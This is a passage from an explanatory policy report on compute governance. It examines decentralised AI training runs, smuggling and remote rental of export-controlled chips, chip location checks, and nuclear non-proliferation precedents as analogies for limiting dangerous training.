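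Avraham and colleagues used this method to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The 330 contributing machines were mostly consumer hardware, and they joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a set of H100s in one place. The run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half as much as INTELLECT-1 and about a twentieth as much as Covenant-72B. No run on mostly consumer hardware has yet reached the scale of those two.

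Reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, suits scattered machines better. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing, and the machines that do it don't need to exchange updates with one another. They can also use a version of the model a few steps out of date.

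Prime Intellect tried this with INTELLECT-2, using attempts generated by more than 800 machines to refine an existing model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used about four times as much compute as those updating the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, though the cause may be reinforcement learning methods in general. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project.

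### Claims of something larger

Several projects have since announced models with more parameters than Covenant-72B, but a high parameter count means little unless the model also trains on a lot of text. Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters but trained on only 1.1 billion tokens over two days before its developers stopped to save money. The run used 48 rented chips in five American data centres and took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, one seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Cruz presents it as a test of the system.

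0G Labs (2026) claimed in a press release that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. It said it had started to retrain the model in public and would publish the weights when it finished.

Covenant-72B's successors on Bittensor have been smaller or remain unfinished. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain services, reported in May that a trillion-parameter run was planned. That summer, the network finished Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion parameters. Contributors competed to improve the best existing version in turn, more than they trained a model jointly. In *Teutonic-I 10B*, dendriteholdings claims that the model has a higher average score than Covenant-72B on 11 tests, but nobody has independently reproduced the result. The next planned model, with 110 billion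 parameters, is still untrained, with its parameters set to random numbers, according to a description reproduced in greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. Covenant-72B therefore still appears to be the largest completed run by compute.

### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less training compute than the biggest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20x a year, compared with 5x a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would close around mid-2031.

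Covenant-72B has not narrowed the gap with frontier models. It used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. If frontier runs have kept growing at 5x a year, the largest by October 2026 would use several thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Compute grew eightfold in the roughly 15 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, which is also about 5x a year. Two runs are thin evidence for a trend, but the 20x figure is high in large part because the projects of 2020 were so small.

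The researcher Ege Erdil, in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, considered the internet too slow and unreliable for frontier training runs. Epoch AI later judged that slow links can probably be overcome and that the shortage of contributed chips is the harder problem. It uses two comparisons to estimate the upper limit on how large a network could get.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. Over 100 days, that speed gives

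(2.43 × 10^18) × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

or about as much as GPT-4 took. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is a very different workload from AI training, so the raw speed doesn't carry over directly.

Bitcoin's mining machines show how much people will invest in hardware when a network pays them, though the machines can't train a model. Epoch AI values the equipment at about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips would support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a frontier model at the end of 2025.

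Epoch AI concludes from these cases that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. The range is wide because growth depends on whether contributors donate their computing or are paid for it. Covenant-72B paid its contributors and attracted an average of 24 at a time.

For now, even a modest private cluster would be faster than the volunteer network. With 20 participants, the network's combined speed was about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second, based on the batch sizes and round lengths that Lidin and colleagues report. Epoch AI's estimate, made during the run, was about ten times higher. By the lower estimate, the thousand H100s in the earlier example are five times as fast as the Covenant network, which would take about four years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP.

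The distance to the frontier matters less if danger begins at a fixed level of capability. Suppose that level takes 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement falls by 3x a year, and the largest decentralised runs grow by 5x a year. The gap, now about 200x, would then shrink by 15x a year and close in about two years, or in about five if the decentralised runs stopped growing. Epoch AI similarly concludes that rules that depend on training happening in large data centres cannot cover models small enough to train over the internet, and that the size of those models will rise.

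### No off switch

Kryś and colleagues have two main worries about decentralised training. One is that it will give more people access to capable models, particularly if companies stop publishing their models' weights. At present it adds very little to that access, because existing open-weight models are years ahead of Covenant-72B.

The other worry is that a decentralised system would be hard to shut down. Today, running an open-weight model on a large scale requires a cluster of expensive chips, and an authority can go to the cluster's owner. In a fully decentralised network, the participants would coordinate among themselves and replace any machine that dropped out. No single owner could stop the training, and nobody would clearly be responsible for it. Kryś and colleagues stress that no training network had become fully decentralised by 2025.

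In April 2026, the founder of Covenant AI quit Bittensor after accusing one of its co-founders of controlling the network from the centre. According to BlockEden.xyz, other contributors then restarted all three of the company's projects from its published code. If that account is right, shutting down the company would not have ended the work, although the restarted network has not yet trained anything on the scale of Covenant-72B.

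The run still depended on identifiable companies. Participants exchanged updates through storage they rented from one firm, Cloudflare, and the validator decided whose work counted. Pluralis admits every machine through a single gatekeeping program and hosts the service that saves copies of the model. A court order to one of these firms would at least have interrupted the work. Such an order would have to come early, because Templar's *Checkpoint One* shows that Covenant-72B's developers were publishing versions of the model while they trained it.

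Heim and Pilz told Transformer that fears about decentralised training were overstated. Scattering the chips doesn't reduce the number a developer needs, and only about a dozen companies own enough to train a frontier model. Governments could track those companies' purchases, and cloud providers know who rents large amounts of computing. They also expected widely separated sites to need conspicuous new cables. That argument looks weaker now that Covenant-72B has been trained over existing connections, but the point about ownership still holds at the frontier. It is less reassuring for models that can be trained on 160 chips, and the Transformer article also warned that a shift towards reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder.

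The developers at Pluralis, who call their approach Protocol Learning, argue that openness lowers the risk because a public network's work is visible and because it keeps powerful AI from belonging to a handful of companies. Kryś and colleagues also count the wider distribution of power as a benefit. Visibility helps outsiders notice a dangerous project, but it doesn't give them a way to stop it.

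Pluralis is also working on models that no participant can copy. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way for participants to train and run a model together without any of them ever holding the complete weights. This would prevent anyone from privately retraining the model to remove its safeguards. But the model would also keep running for as long as enough participants wanted it to, even if its original developers changed their minds about it.

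### Open projects and secret ones

All the runs described here took place in public, because a network of strangers grows by letting new people know it exists. Their organisers advertised for participants, and several published their code. Bittensor keeps a time-stamped record of who contributed what.

A secret project can't recruit that way, because any new participant might talk, and a public call for chips to train a forbidden model would reach the police as quickly as it reached sympathisers. Open networks also attract saboteurs. Cruz reports that the first public version of the system behind Orion-100B collapsed almost immediately in June 2025, partly because participants attacked it.

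These projects therefore give little support to the premise that a rogue actor can keep its training hidden. A decentralised run that broke the law openly would pose a different problem, because the authorities would know about it from the first day but might have no power over participants in other countries. Governments could extend their oversight by requiring even small clusters to register, as some proposals for capping the speed of training would.

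An actor who wants to train at large scale in secret has to supply its own chips. INTELLECT-1 used 112 chips and Covenant-72B about 160 at a time, far fewer than the thousand in the earlier example.

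## Smuggled and rented chips

An actor that wants large amounts of compute can buy, smuggle or rent chips. The best evidence on how hard this is comes from export controls, which the US has used since 2022 to try to keep the most capable AI chips from buyers in China. Those buyers have plenty of money and strong reasons to get around the rules. Unlike the rogue actor, though, Chinese companies train their models openly and often publish the results, so their case offers little evidence on whether a buyer could hide what it does with the chips.

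### What the rules bar

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance limits. It tightened the rules a year later. BIS said the rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage.

Policy has changed several times since. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the earlier rules. It relented in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, an H100 with more memory, and that the government would take 25% of the proceeds, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*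 reports that a year later Nvidia had stopped those sales. Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, remain barred.

### How many chips got through

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of export-controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand (CNAS, 2023). CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) puts the number for 2024 at about 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

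The range is wide because of the method. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the CNAS researchers, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, relied on press reports to estimate how many sellers operate in China and how many chips each one sells in a year. They then multiplied the two. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) follows them in assuming 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year:

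low end: 38 × 204 ≈ 8,000 chips

middle: 75 × 1,600 ≈ 120,000 chips

high end: 150 × 12,000 = 1.8 million chips

(The middle values are geometric means.) Both guesses are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the published range is narrower than this.

Epoch AI added a second method, based on the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists had described by the end of 2025. Those cases involved nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and raised it to account for smuggling that nobody noticed. It guessed that about 25% of smuggling gets noticed, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

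The result of this calculation depends most on the share of smuggling that gets noticed. Suppose the known cases delivered 200,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be 250,000 if they make up 80% of all smuggling, and 2 million if they make up 10%. The estimate from sellers in China helps narrow this range, but it draws on some of the same newspaper investigations, so it isn't a fully independent check.

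Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of all the AI compute in China, and its lower bound is nearly a fifth. These figures contradict Nvidia's claim in October 2026 that the amount was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

The controls still had some effect. By the same figures, China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. That was about a tenth of the 20 million that chip companies had sold worldwide.

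### The prosecutions

On 8 December 2025, the day of Trump's announcement about the H200, the Justice Department revealed an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, with more than $50 million in funding from China. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from the case that probably reached China. Prosecutors charged two other men, who are presumed innocent unless convicted.

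The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what prompted the investigation. At some point federal officers detained some of the equipment, and prosecutors allege that one of the men then discussed what story would get it released.

A much larger case followed in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* accuses three men, one of whom was still a fugitive, of sending American-assembled servers to China. Epoch AI and the press identify the manufacturer as Supermicro. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth went to China in three weeks of spring 2025. These are allegations too. Epoch AI estimates the total at about 141,000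 H100-equivalents if every server reached China, and thinks the indictment suggests that at least half did.

BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the case became public. Epoch AI observes that catching a smuggler is easier than catching a shipment, because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. Such an arrest helps punish those involved but may come too late to stop a training run. About ten months passed between the spring 2025 deliveries and the indictment, and a large run takes three or four months.

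The other very large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia had recorded about 86,000 at the company's sites, which left 50,000 unaccounted for. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang has said that Nvidia counted every chip. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures* describes a later Bloomberg report of Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. The US Justice Department took over the investigation in 2026, and Huang briefly resigned that November after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

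An inspection can also fail to stop a sale. Epoch AI's list of reported smuggling includes a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, whose size prompted a visit from Nvidia staff.

### What the chips could train

The table converts these estimates into training time, assuming as before that each H100-equivalent runs at 40% of its peak speed. The last column is for a run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025.

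| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, chips believed to have reached China | 1,776 | 5.4 months | 23 years |
| Megaspeed, chips unaccounted for | 111,000 | 3 days | 4.3 months |
| Supermicro case, if every server arrived | 141,000 | 2 days | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggling through 2025 | 660,000 | 11 hours | 22 days |

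The last row is a theoretical maximum, because the chips went to many buyers and nobody could run them as a single cluster. The Megaspeed and Supermicro rows are more informative. If the allegations are right, a single scheme moved enough chips for a training run at the mid-2025 frontier. The largest runs have grown since then. If they kept growing at 5x a year, those of late 2026 are about ten times as big as Grok 4's, and the chips in the Supermicro case would take almost three years to complete one.

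Even the small case matters if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability. In about 65 days, Hao Global's 1,776 chips would supply as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used for V3's final training run.

The chips DeepSeek trains on are disputed. The H800s it reported using for V3 were legal to sell to China until the rules changed in October 2023. Singapore has charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips that went to DeepSeek, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Neither the charges nor the claim proves that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled chips. Even if DePue is right about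 the Blackwells, the companies could have rented them abroad, which US rules generally allowed at the time.

### Small buyers and tolerated ones

Selling a controlled chip is not a crime inside China. Epoch AI cites reporters who found more than 70 distributors advertising openly, many with dozens of chips to sell. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Buyers there don't need to hide from their own government, and the people who risk prison are mostly middlemen in other countries.

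For such a buyer, the controls mainly raise the price of chips. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. In its list of cases, H100s in servers cost about $25,000 each before the markup, so a thousand smuggled ones would cost $37 million to $50 million. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, that offsets a doubled price in about eight months. The controls can delay a company longer if it needs more chips than smugglers can supply, as anyone trying to match the American frontier probably does.

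A small group that wanted to train a forbidden model couldn't buy chips openly from a stall in a country that enforced the ban, and a thousand chips would cost more than almost any such group could raise. The success of Chinese firms is therefore poor evidence that a handful of extremists could do the same. But the export controls are no evidence that governments could stop such a group, because they restrict chips by destination. Outside the restricted countries, a buyer with enough money could usually order the chips legally, and no export rule would require the buyer to explain what they were for.

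The case is most informative about a state that rejects the limits others have agreed on, or lets its companies ignore them. For such a state, the objection's first premise looks correct. A tolerant government and a few billion dollars were apparently enough to get hundreds of thousands of chips past a control that the United States was trying to enforce, though Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

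### Renting instead of owning

A company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad, sending its program and data over the internet and getting the trained model back the same way. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate doesn't include rented chips. According to Singh, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

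For years BIS held that export law didn't apply to such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance in which BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity isn't shipping the customer any goods, software or technology.

Renting out chips gives a regulator some advantages over selling them. The data centre keeps the chips, so it can cut a customer off mid-run, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled server. It also has billing records. These advantages help only if the data centre knows who the customer is. Banks have long had to establish a customer's identity and true owners, and "know your customer" rules would extend that duty to cloud companies.

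In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the executive order that had called for the training reports. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order.

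BIS returned to the problem in November 2026, with a rule that took effect on the 19th. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that existing restrictions should not be open to circumvention through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will give a company based in China, or in another restricted country, more than a set amount of computing power. The amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. For an H100:

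990 × 16 = 15,840

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan that the government never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, the supplier must resolve this before shipping. Linked data centres count as one, and centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence unless the recipient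 is an American company whose supplier files monthly reports.

The rule may not survive a challenge in court. BIS had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over cloud services, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS can claim that power without such a law. The bill hasn't passed into law, but in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to add similar provisions to the annual defence bill as part of the AI Overwatch Act. That act would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia says it supports putting the remote-access rules into law.

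These rules depend much more on who the customer is than on what it trains. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the 22 countries in the main restricted group. A company based in France could rent 5,000 chips for any purpose without coming near the threshold. The 2024 proposal was closer to what a limit on dangerous training would need because it would have required reports about the training itself, though only for foreign customers.

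### Checking where a chip is

Smuggling is hard to trace partly because manufacturers usually don't know where a chip is after they sell it. Location checks are meant to change that, using the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a query. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip is replying, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

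maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × delay ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is registered to a data centre in southern Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds (0.004 seconds), the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 400 km away

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least

2 × 3,800 ÷ 200,000 = 0.038 seconds

or 38 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in Shanghai. It could still be anywhere within 400 kilometres, including parts of Indonesia, but that is precise enough to tell whether it has gone to China.

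The check is much better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it was smuggled. A quick reply firmly limits how far away the chip can be, provided its key has stayed secret, but a slow reply may only be due to a busy network or a long cable route. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in China, or switched off. Inspectors still have to visit when a reply is slow or missing, so the method mostly saves them trips to sites where nothing is wrong.

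Nvidia already has software that does something similar. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, collects data on how a customer's chips are running and estimates their location from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Customers install it themselves, and at first it was voluntary. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to hinder smuggling because operators could decline to take part. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software then covered just over 100,000 chips, no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity.

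The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would go further and require a way to locate advanced chips sent abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip itself. A Georgetown research centre concluded in September 2026 that signals were the cheapest option. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had objected in March that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that of course they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. By early December the act was in the defence bill alongside the AI Overwatch Act, and Eastland expected the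 defence bill to pass, as it has every year for half a century.

Even then, the government would only learn where a chip is. Neither the act nor Nvidia's software provides a way to switch off a stolen chip, which Nvidia deliberately left out to avoid fears of a remote kill switch. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online. Without a measure like this, the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China will keep working. A location check would also not detect a rogue company that bought its chips legally and ran them at the address it had given.

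## Secret nuclear programmes as a comparison

For more than half a century, nuclear inspectors have checked whether countries misuse the material and equipment they hold legally, and have tried to find out whether they are hiding more. Writers on AI policy often refer to this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it.

Many advocates of compute limits compare chips to enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. Bombs can also be made from plutonium, which is produced in reactors. Enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, so governments can guard it even though they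 can't keep the physics secret. Advocates argue that governments can control AI in a similar way by controlling advanced chips.

A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and can then be used again. The finished model corresponds to the enriched uranium.

### A bomb design from published sources

In spring 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design a bomb without using any secrets. It wanted to know how hard this would be for the "Nth country", the next state to try to get a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, describes the experiment.

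David Dobson and David Pipkorn had only recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read only published work, though the laboratory gave them unclassified technical help and computer time. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

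After about three person-years of work, Dobson and Selden had a design for a plutonium bomb, and in April 1967 the laboratory put it through a "hypothetical test". They learned the result only after their final briefing. If built, the bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

The design had cost a few junior salaries, but the Nth country would still have lacked plutonium. Producing it would be the major expense, according to an appendix to the laboratory's report, with an estimated $60 million for the reactor and processing plants and about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

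The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) describes the report as an official finding that bomb design had essentially no secrets left. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, was more careful. He doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, since these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs in their field. He also thought that practical understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints, and the three never had to build anything. The experiment is good evidence that a capable state can work out a design for itself, but weaker evidence that know-how is no obstacle. The students who copied GPT-2 did produce a working model, but only because Google had lent them the chips.

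### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them, and accepts checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains how the checks work. Each country declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in them. Inspectors then visit to check the accounts by counting containers, measuring radiation, taking samples and reviewing camera footage.

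The standard agreement covered only facilities that a country declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty and let inspectors in while building enrichment plants that it didn't declare, and the inspectors missed them. The world learned how far Iraq had got only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there. According to Baker, Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons.

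Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each country can choose to adopt. It adds three things:

1. The country must declare much more, including uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material.
2. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice.
3. Inspectors can also ask to visit any other location to take environmental samples. A country that can't allow this must try to satisfy them some other way, for instance at a neighbouring site.

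More than half of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons have adopted the protocol, including most of those that handle a lot of nuclear material.

Even with these powers, inspectors need to know where to look. Baker finds that the IAEA cannot reliably search a country for hidden plants on its own and depends on tips from national intelligence agencies. The agencies benefit too, because other governments may accept a finding from international inspectors that they would distrust from a spy service.

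Baker counts no known major failure under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors under the older agreements alone repeatedly missed secret plants, but in every case someone discovered the weapons programme, or the country dropped it, before it produced a bomb. Baker's count would not include a plant that nobody ever found, but decades have passed and no country covered by the protocol has turned out to have a bomb.

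A regulator that inspected only registered data centres would be in the same position as the IAEA before 1991. More thorough checks at those sites would give a rogue developer more reason to build elsewhere.

### The Khan network

Iraq built most of its programme itself, with equipment it bought abroad, while others tried to buy a complete programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that helped develop centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and became a leading figure in its enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and a group of middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using parts made by workshops in several countries. Libya also received a bomb design.

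American and British intelligence services followed Khan's network for years before they acted. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya announced in December that it would give up its weapons programmes, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. Pakistan's president pardoned him but kept him under house arrest for five years.

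The Khan case is discouraging evidence about smuggling. Export controls failed for about 15 years to stop Khan, who had friends in government, and intelligence work exposed him, much as intelligence tips lead inspectors to hidden plants. Yet Libya, which had a bomb design and crates of centrifuge parts, never got a working enrichment plant. Assembling thousands of delicate machines and keeping them running takes skills that Khan couldn't supply. Smuggled AI servers arrive largely ready to use, and engineers at Chinese AI companies already know how to run them. Smuggled chips therefore bring a buyer much closer to a finished product than smuggled centrifuge parts did.

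### Iran and the limit on speed

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers is the closest nuclear precedent for proposals to cap the speed of AI training. It let Iran keep enriching uranium, but slowly. It cut the number of installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 for ten years, and only 5,060 of those could enrich uranium. It also capped Iran's enrichment level at 3.67% and its stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms.

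The purpose was to lengthen "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to break the rules. In simplified form:

breakout time = (W − S) ÷ R

W is the enrichment work that one bomb requires, S is the work Iran has already done on the uranium in its stockpile, and R is the work its centrifuges do each month. The cap on centrifuges lowered R, and the limits on the stockpile lowered S. American officials estimated that breakout time would rise from two or three months to about a year.

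A rate limit like this doesn't prevent a bomb, but a year's warning gives inspectors time to notice a violation and other governments time to respond. Limiting chips slows a training run in the same way, since a tenth of the chips take ten times as long. An open-weight model is the counterpart of the stockpile, because an actor who starts from one already has most of the work done.

The agreement held for about three years. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. The IAEA says the disruption to its monitoring of the agreement began in February 2021. The Biden administration tried to revive the deal, but Iran rejected a draft in 2022, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. By late 2024, Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one bomb in two weeks or less, though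 it would probably have needed several months or more than a year to build a warhead and fit it to a missile.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Baker reports that the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as enough for one bomb, so the stockpile held the material for about

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 bombs

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, gave a similar figure of up to ten, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran denies ever having sought a bomb.

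On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except a new one at Isfahan. Inspectors had been due to visit that plant for the first time on the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

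Until then, the IAEA had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. European governments brought back UN sanctions in September 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. In November 2026 Grossi reported that the agency could not verify where the uranium was, or conclude that Iran had kept it out of weapons work. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that the United States, France, Germany and Britain want inspectors back at once, while Iran, Russia and China say full inspections can resume only when the attacks and threats stop.

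For years, the monitoring worked better than the response to it. Inspectors had less access after 2021, but they continued to measure the stockpile, and anyone who followed their reports could see breakout time shrink from a year to two weeks. Governments responded with talks, which failed, and then with air strikes. The strikes wrecked most of the enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections that had shown where the uranium was. A government that bombed a data centre to enforce a limit on training could face the same problem if its rival then refused to let anyone inspect its other data centres.

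The United States, the agreement's largest enforcer, also left it while Iran was still complying. This contradicts the usual assumption in arguments about rogue actors that the law-abiding side will go on enforcing the rules.

### Three inspections or seven

Even governments that want an agreement have to decide how much undetected cheating to risk. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides agreed that inspectors would visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven.

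An August 2026 article in the security magazine War on the Rocks cites this dispute as a warning for AI agreements. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not figures experts had derived from seismology. The Soviets also had to weigh the risk that inspectors would spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they disagreed on other points too. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

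A made-up example shows how much the extra visits would have helped. Suppose that 50 tremors in a year look suspicious, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. They would have a 6% chance of catching the test with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. If ten of the 50 tremors were tests, the chance of catching at least one would be about 50% with three visits and 81% with seven. Real inspectors would start with the most suspicious tremors and do better, but they still couldn't be certain of catching a test.

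A country developing better bombs needs a series of tests, so even a modest chance of detecting each one adds up to a larger chance of detecting at least one. A rogue AI developer might need only one successful training run. But a run lasts for months and usually follows many smaller trials, so inspectors would have more than one opportunity to find it.

The IAEA made a similar choice when it set its standard for declared facilities. According to Baker, its inspectors measure enough samples to have a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material. Taking more measurements would raise that chance, but each additional one would raise it by less. No government has yet had to say what chance of missing a forbidden training run it would accept.

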